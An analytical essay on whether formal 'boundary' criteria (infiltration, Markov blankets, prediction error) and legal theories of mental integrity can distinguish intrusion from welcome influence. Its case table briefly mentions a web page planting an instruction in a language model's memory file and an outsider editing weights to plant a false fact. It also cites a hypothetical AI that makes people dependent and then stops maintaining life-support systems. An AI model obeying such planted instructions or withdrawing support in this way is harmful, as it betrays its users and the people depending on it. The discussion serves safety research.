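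Without the hole, anyone who controls the chemical still controls the cell's interior, even though infiltration is zero. The measure depends on the route an influence takes, not on what it does inside. This makes it hard to use the measure to separate viruses from nutrients. Critch's variables describe the world in full detail, so when a virus attaches to a receptor, its genes are arguably part of the boundary's state. If the virus then enters by the usual route, P already contains the information that gets in, and infiltration may be as low for the virus as for glucose.

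Infiltration also depends on which events the modeller considers possible. If an electrician were certain to rewire a thermostat at noon, the rewiring would add no infiltration, because a certain event carries no information. To detect the rewiring, the modeller has to include histories in which the electrician does not come.

Critch also defines a decision rule, which takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule doesn't take the environment as an input, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Critch defines a living system as one that makes decisions that keep some such rule true of it. The agent that pressed a button and damaged its own program would fail this condition.

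Critch uses the decision rule to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. In his example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. Alex opens up first. If Bailey's decision rule is still operating and leads Bailey to open up too, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant doubted that the boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts. Critch suggested using Shapley values to work out whether the interior or the environment has more control over each feature. Garrabrant replied that both, or neither, might seem to control some features. The pupil of the eye could be an example, since it responds to both light and excitement.

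### Whether a model of the agent predicts worse

The reply under Lakin's post, apparently by davidad, starts from a causal model of the agent that leaves out most physical detail. For example, a model of a person has a causal arrow from sounds to the mind through hearing, but none for a blast that tears an eardrum. An influence pierces the boundary if it increases the model's prediction error relative to the best model with the same variables that allows any causal arrows across the boundary.

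Suppose a model predicts that a woman will answer 95 per cent of the time when somebody speaks to her, and she does. Then an explosion damages her hearing, and she answers only 10 per cent of the time. One way to measure the model's error is to average −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened.

| Situation | She answers | Error of the ordinary model | Error with extra arrows allowed | Difference |
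|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |
| After the explosion | 10% | 3.90 bits | 0.47 bits | 3.43 bits |
| A question she may not want to answer | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

In the last row, both models correctly give her a 50 per cent chance of answering. Her behaviour is harder to predict than in ordinary conversation, but extra arrows would not improve the prediction, so the question does not pierce her boundary.

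If both models fit as well as possible, the difference between their errors, measured this way, equals Critch's infiltration. For the cell with a hole that opens a quarter of the time, the best model without the extra arrow has an error of 0.544 bits and the best model with it has an error of 0.406 bits, so the infiltration is 0.138 bits. In the reply, however, the ordinary model appears to stay fixed as a description of a typical agent, and the test is whether an influence takes the agent outside that description.

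This explains the reply's different verdicts on ordinary speech and damaging sound. According to the reply, trapping somebody with concrete probably pierces the boundary too, because in the model, people can walk from one street to the next. But pouring more concrete around somebody who is already effectively a prisoner would add no prediction error. The criterion can therefore miss a further wrong to somebody already wronged.

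The same feature explains why the reply called advertising a weak point. Typical people live among advertisements, so a model of them can predict the effects of advertising well, however harmful those effects are. The model might fail if an AI used an entirely new form of persuasion, but perhaps not if it used familiar methods very skilfully.

The reply called for additional criteria against psychological harm, including extreme persuasion. It suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. AI supervisors of roughly human ability would reject any proposed action they could interpret as a meaningful message. The reply also suggested using a formal definition of deception, although this would mean modelling mental states as beliefs about the world, which it described as not entirely accurate. A commenter objected that the ban was probably unrealistic,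 because countries already use such systems in economic competition and advertisers have an incentive to break it.

### Whether a Markov blanket can locate the agent

Applying either criterion requires knowing where the agent is. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that Markov blankets cannot provide this information. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates his objection with a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. Each variable in the model describes a small region of space at one moment, and a blanket is a fixed set of these variables. If the blanket encloses both possible paths, it includes some empty air. If it encloses neither, it no longer contains the grasshopper after the hop.

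To give the grasshopper its own variable, one that follows it wherever it goes, a modeller would already have to have found the agent that the blanket was supposed to locate. Demski (2023) makes this argument in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* and credits it to Sam Eisenstat.

Demski later withdrew part of the argument after a commenter pointed out that the variables in a blanket need not correspond to fixed places. They could be quantities such as the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is. Critch's definition seems to allow this, because the boundary can be any suitable function of the state of the world.

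Demski and Eisenstat thought this answer had a drawback. Such quantities may have no clear position in a causal graph, which would make it difficult to say which are inputs and which are outputs. Another participant suggested building a high-level causal model whose interventions correspond to interventions on the detailed one. That might restore the distinction, but somebody would first have to find a suitable model.

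A similar dispute concerns the neuroscientist Karl Friston's use of Markov blankets to describe the boundaries of living things. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object that a blanket belongs to a model, and that finding one in the model does not show that the real system has a boundary in the same place. They call the statistical tool a Pearl blanket and the supposed physical boundary a Friston blanket.

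Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine make the leg kick, and they may fire because a doctor's hammer struck the knee or because the patient's brain sent a command. Suppose a modeller treats the command as internal and looks for the patient's Markov blanket, the variables that separate the command from everything else. The blanket must include the doctor's hammer, because once the modeller knows that the neurons have fired, learning that the hammer struck makes a command from the brain less likely.

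Critch's version largely avoids this result because it accounts for time and the direction of influence. But he takes the division into interior, boundary and environment as given, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the division depends on the modeller. The modeller has to choose which variables are internal before looking for the blanket. The chosen level of detail also matters, because between any event in the world and the brain there is always a closer cause, down to the chemicals at the last synapse.

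One of the more than 30 published commentaries on the paper argued that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to find a single boundary, and that relying on further assumptions need not make the result arbitrary. This is a reasonable defence of blankets as a scientific tool, but it is less helpful for prohibiting intrusion, because two modellers with equally good reasons for their boundaries could disagree about whether an intrusion had occurred.

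### Ten cases and four tests

Suppose that people have agreed where the boundary is. The agent is a cell, a person, or a language model together with its memory file. There are then at least four tests for intrusion that do not mention preferences:

- whether the agent responds differently to the same further inputs
- whether this difference remains after its cause has gone
- whether the influence bypassed the agent's usual channels
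- whether it makes a model of a typical agent of that kind predict worse.

The table applies these tests to ten cases. The last column gives ordinary judgement, which for a language model means the judgement of the people who legitimately run or use it.

| Case | Response changed | Outlasts cause | Bypasses usual channel | Model predicts worse | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrient: a well-fed cell absorbs more glucose | no | no | no | no | welcome |
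| Virus: poliovirus infects a cell | yes | yes | no | yes | unwelcome |
| Mutagen: ultraviolet light damages a gene | yes | yes | yes | yes | unwelcome |
| Vaccine: a person agrees to an injection | yes | yes | yes | no | welcome |
| Surgery: a patient agrees to the removal of a tumour | yes | yes | yes | yes | welcome |
| Lesson: a class learns a new fire drill | yes | yes | no | no | welcome |
| Propaganda: repetition makes a false claim convincing | yes | yes | no | no | unwelcome |
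| Prompt: a user asks for answers in Italian | yes | no | no | no | welcome |
| Weight edit: an outsider plants a false fact | yes | yes | yes | yes | unwelcome |
| Memory write: a web page plants an instruction | yes | yes | no | unclear | unwelcome |

Some of these entries are debatable. Surgery gets a "yes" for prediction mainly because a patient under anaesthetic does not respond as a model of a typical person predicts. Once the patient recovers, the model may work as well as before. The entry for the memory write depends on what the observer's model includes. An observer who knows the file's contents can predict that the agent will follow the planted instruction, while one who expects the agent to follow only its user will be wrong.

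If "yes" means intrusion, the test of changed responses matches ordinary judgement in six cases, persistence in seven, and bypassing the usual channel in five. Prediction matches it in seven or eight, depending on how the memory write is classified. These totals are not very informative, because a different selection of cases would change them.

Some cases that people ordinarily judge differently have identical answers to the four questions. The fire drill and the propaganda both arrive through the senses, change how people respond, have lasting effects, and leave people predictable. Surgery and the planted fact also match each other on all four. A rule that uses only these answers, however it combines them, can therefore classify at most eight of the ten cases correctly.

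Measuring the size of each effect might separate the identical cases, but it could class the welcome influence as the intrusion. A good teacher may change a pupil's responses far more, and for longer, than propaganda does.

### Harmful inputs and welcome changes

Some influences harm a person but leave his mechanism intact, and they show no sign of intrusion on any of the tests. Suppose a man receives a forged letter from his bank and transfers his savings to a thief. He reads the letter in the usual way and does what he would have done if it had been real. Anyone who knew him well could have predicted the transfer, and he would respond to a second letter by the same rule, unless the experience had taught him to be suspicious.

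Failing to help somebody does not cross a boundary. The reply under Lakin's post accepted this and concluded that a safety plan would need separate goals, such as providing clean water. The comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023) include a more extreme example, in which an AI runs the whole economy until people can no longer manage without it, then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Lakin suggested that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a form of theft. That may be right, but it relies on a rule about promises in addition to a measure of infiltration.

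Protecting a boundary also doesn't prevent dangers that arise inside it. The compilation quotes a description of davidad's plan in which boundaries could help prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops within the Markov blanket.

The distinction can also err in the other direction, by treating a welcome change to the mechanism as an intrusion. A commenter on Lakin's compilation gave surgery as an example of an ethical intrusion. Lakin replied that consent removes the conflict here, though not in every case. Another example was killing Hitler in 1940. Lakin wondered whether the theory might need to minimise total violations, which would permit one violation to prevent many others. But he disliked how close this came to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences.

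The four tests do not distinguish a welcome correction to an AI system from an attack. When the user in the grid example corrects the agent's reward function so that it collects diamonds instead of rocks, the agent's responses change, the change lasts, and a model of the old agent predicts its behavior less accurately. An attacker who made the opposite change would get the same test results.

### Direct and indirect interventions on minds

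Lawyers and ethicists have debated a similar distinction for about two decades. Many legal systems protect the body against unwanted interference. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) discuss whether the law should protect the mind similarly. They credit Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel with a seminal 2014 proposal for a right to mental self-determination.

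Bublitz's *Why Means Matter* defends a legal distinction between indirect and direct interventions. Indirect interventions are stimuli that a person perceives through the senses, such as a speech or a photograph. Direct interventions, such as drugs or electrodes, reach the brain by other routes. The definitions refer to causal pathways and do not assume that the mind is separate from the brain.

Bublitz gives two reasons to treat direct and indirect interventions differently. The first is that people usually have more control over what they perceive. They can look away from an advertisement or think of objections to it, whereas a drug in their food may give them no such opportunity. The second is that direct interventions misappropriate mechanisms of the brain. He concludes that the law should prohibit direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, and should presume that indirect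 ones are permissible, especially when they are exercises of free speech.

The philosopher Neil Levy takes the opposite view. In *St Cross Seminar Cognitive Enhancement Defending Parity Principle*, he defends a parity principle under which the means of changing a mind is morally irrelevant and what matters is the effect on the person. His earlier *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* bases a similar conclusion on the idea that a person's mind can extend beyond the skull. If a notebook can be part of someone's mind, an intervention is not especially objectionable just because it takes place inside the head.

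The parity principle does not depend on this idea. *Extended Mind Control* (2006) reports a remark by the philosopher David Chalmers that one could simply recognise that outside causes affect the mind and be as concerned about them as about direct manipulation of the brain. The note adds that all manipulation eventually affects the brain, so the real contrast is between direct and indirect manipulation.

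Much of the disagreement depends on whether loss of control counts as part of the means or part of the effect. Suppose a food company could make people eat more either by adding an appetite stimulant or by running an advertising campaign, and both worked equally well. Bublitz can object to the stimulant because customers have no chance to resist it. Levy can answer that losing the chance to resist is one of the stimulant's effects. On this view, the two methods would be equally bad if the advertisements left customers equally unable to resist. The route an intervention takes is then often useful evidence about its effects, but has no importance of its own.

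In *Protecting Minds* (Douglas, 2026), Thomas Douglas argues for a right against some actions that alter a person's mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons that bear on the change. This criterion does not depend on the route. Physically altering someone's brain states without consent is the clearest infringement, but subliminal images and conditioning can also infringe the right. Loot boxes in computer games, which give players random prizes, are one example of such conditioning. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'*, the right covers only significant alterations.

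Douglas's criterion can separate the fire drill from mere repetition, which have identical answers in the table. The drill works because the pupils understand that the front door may be dangerous, while mere repetition gives no new reason to believe a claim. Pylyshyn's test of whether a change follows from the meaning of an influence would separate them similarly. But neither test applies to a cell, and Douglas's also requires a view about what counts as a reason. On many accounts, a person's reasons depend partly on what they want. For example, learning that the front corridor fills with smoke gives someone a reason to use the back door if they want to get out alive.

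Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel question the right to mental integrity itself. They argue that it is unnecessary, because more familiar rights already cover the relevant wrongs, and that it would demand too much, since people are generally allowed to influence one another's minds. Sean Aas responds by comparing it with rights to the integrity of bodies, territory and data. Mendlow (2018) defines the right more narrowly, as freedom from "direct and forcible manipulation", and uses it to help explain why the law does not punish people for their thoughts.

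### Whether "usual" and "normal" bring preferences back

Bublitz's claim that some interventions misappropriate the brain's mechanisms implies that those mechanisms have a proper use. The four tests may contain a similar assumption, because they refer to a usual channel and a typical agent. Sceptics can argue that such words conceal a judgement about what is good for the agent.

If "usual" only means frequent, the sceptics are wrong, because anyone can count how often something happens. But frequency does not separate welcome intake from intrusion. People often catch colds, and the viruses enter by the same few routes, so a model of typical people should predict infection fairly well. If propaganda became common enough, it too would be a usual influence. A new vaccine would count as an intrusion for the first person to receive it, because it would be an unusual influence.

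Function offers a more promising meaning of "welcome". A biologist can say that the LDL receptor exists because, over many generations, cells that used it to take in cholesterol did better than those that did not. Admitting cold viruses did nothing to preserve it. This claim is about history and attributes no wishes to the cell. It gives the sceptics a good answer for the virus and the nutrient, and perhaps for most cases in biology.

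Function is a less reliable test of what is welcome for people, because natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not they make anyone's life better. A contraceptive pill stops part of the body from performing its function, and many people take it for that reason. With machines, the function usually comes from the designers or users. Saying that a memory file is for the user's notes and not for a stranger's instructions describes what those people want, so the test still depends on preferences, though not the AI system's own.

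Critch's paramecium example suggests a way to define normal working without referring to function. An influence could count as intake if it enters only because the agent's own decision rule lets it in, and a different output from the rule would have kept it out. The surgery meets this condition because it happens only if the patient agrees. An observer could test for this without knowing why the patient agreed or whether the operation was a good idea. The condition would exclude ultraviolet damage and an outsider's edit to the weights, because neither depends on a decision by the agent.

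This seems the best reply to the sceptics, because it relies on a fact about control rather than on the content of a preference. Critch still describes preserving a boundary as a preference, but a special kind that others can verify more objectively than most. He also speculates that living systems tend to develop shared rules for respecting boundaries, partly because they can define boundaries through information and causation without knowing one another's particular tastes.

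Control by the agent's decision rule does not separate lessons from propaganda, since people can choose to listen to either. This criterion also requires the decision rule to be intact. A patient who agrees to an operation because of a surgeon's lies has made a decision, and so has a person who accepts another dose of an addictive drug. To reject these decisions, an observer has to compare the person's present rule with an earlier or healthier one and decide which one counts.

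For some agents there is no obvious version to choose. A commenter under Critch's post asked when a baby acquires its boundaries, and how a theory should describe a dying person who gradually loses control over several years. A parent who teaches a child to speak changes the rule by which the child will later accept or refuse other influences, and does so before the child can agree.
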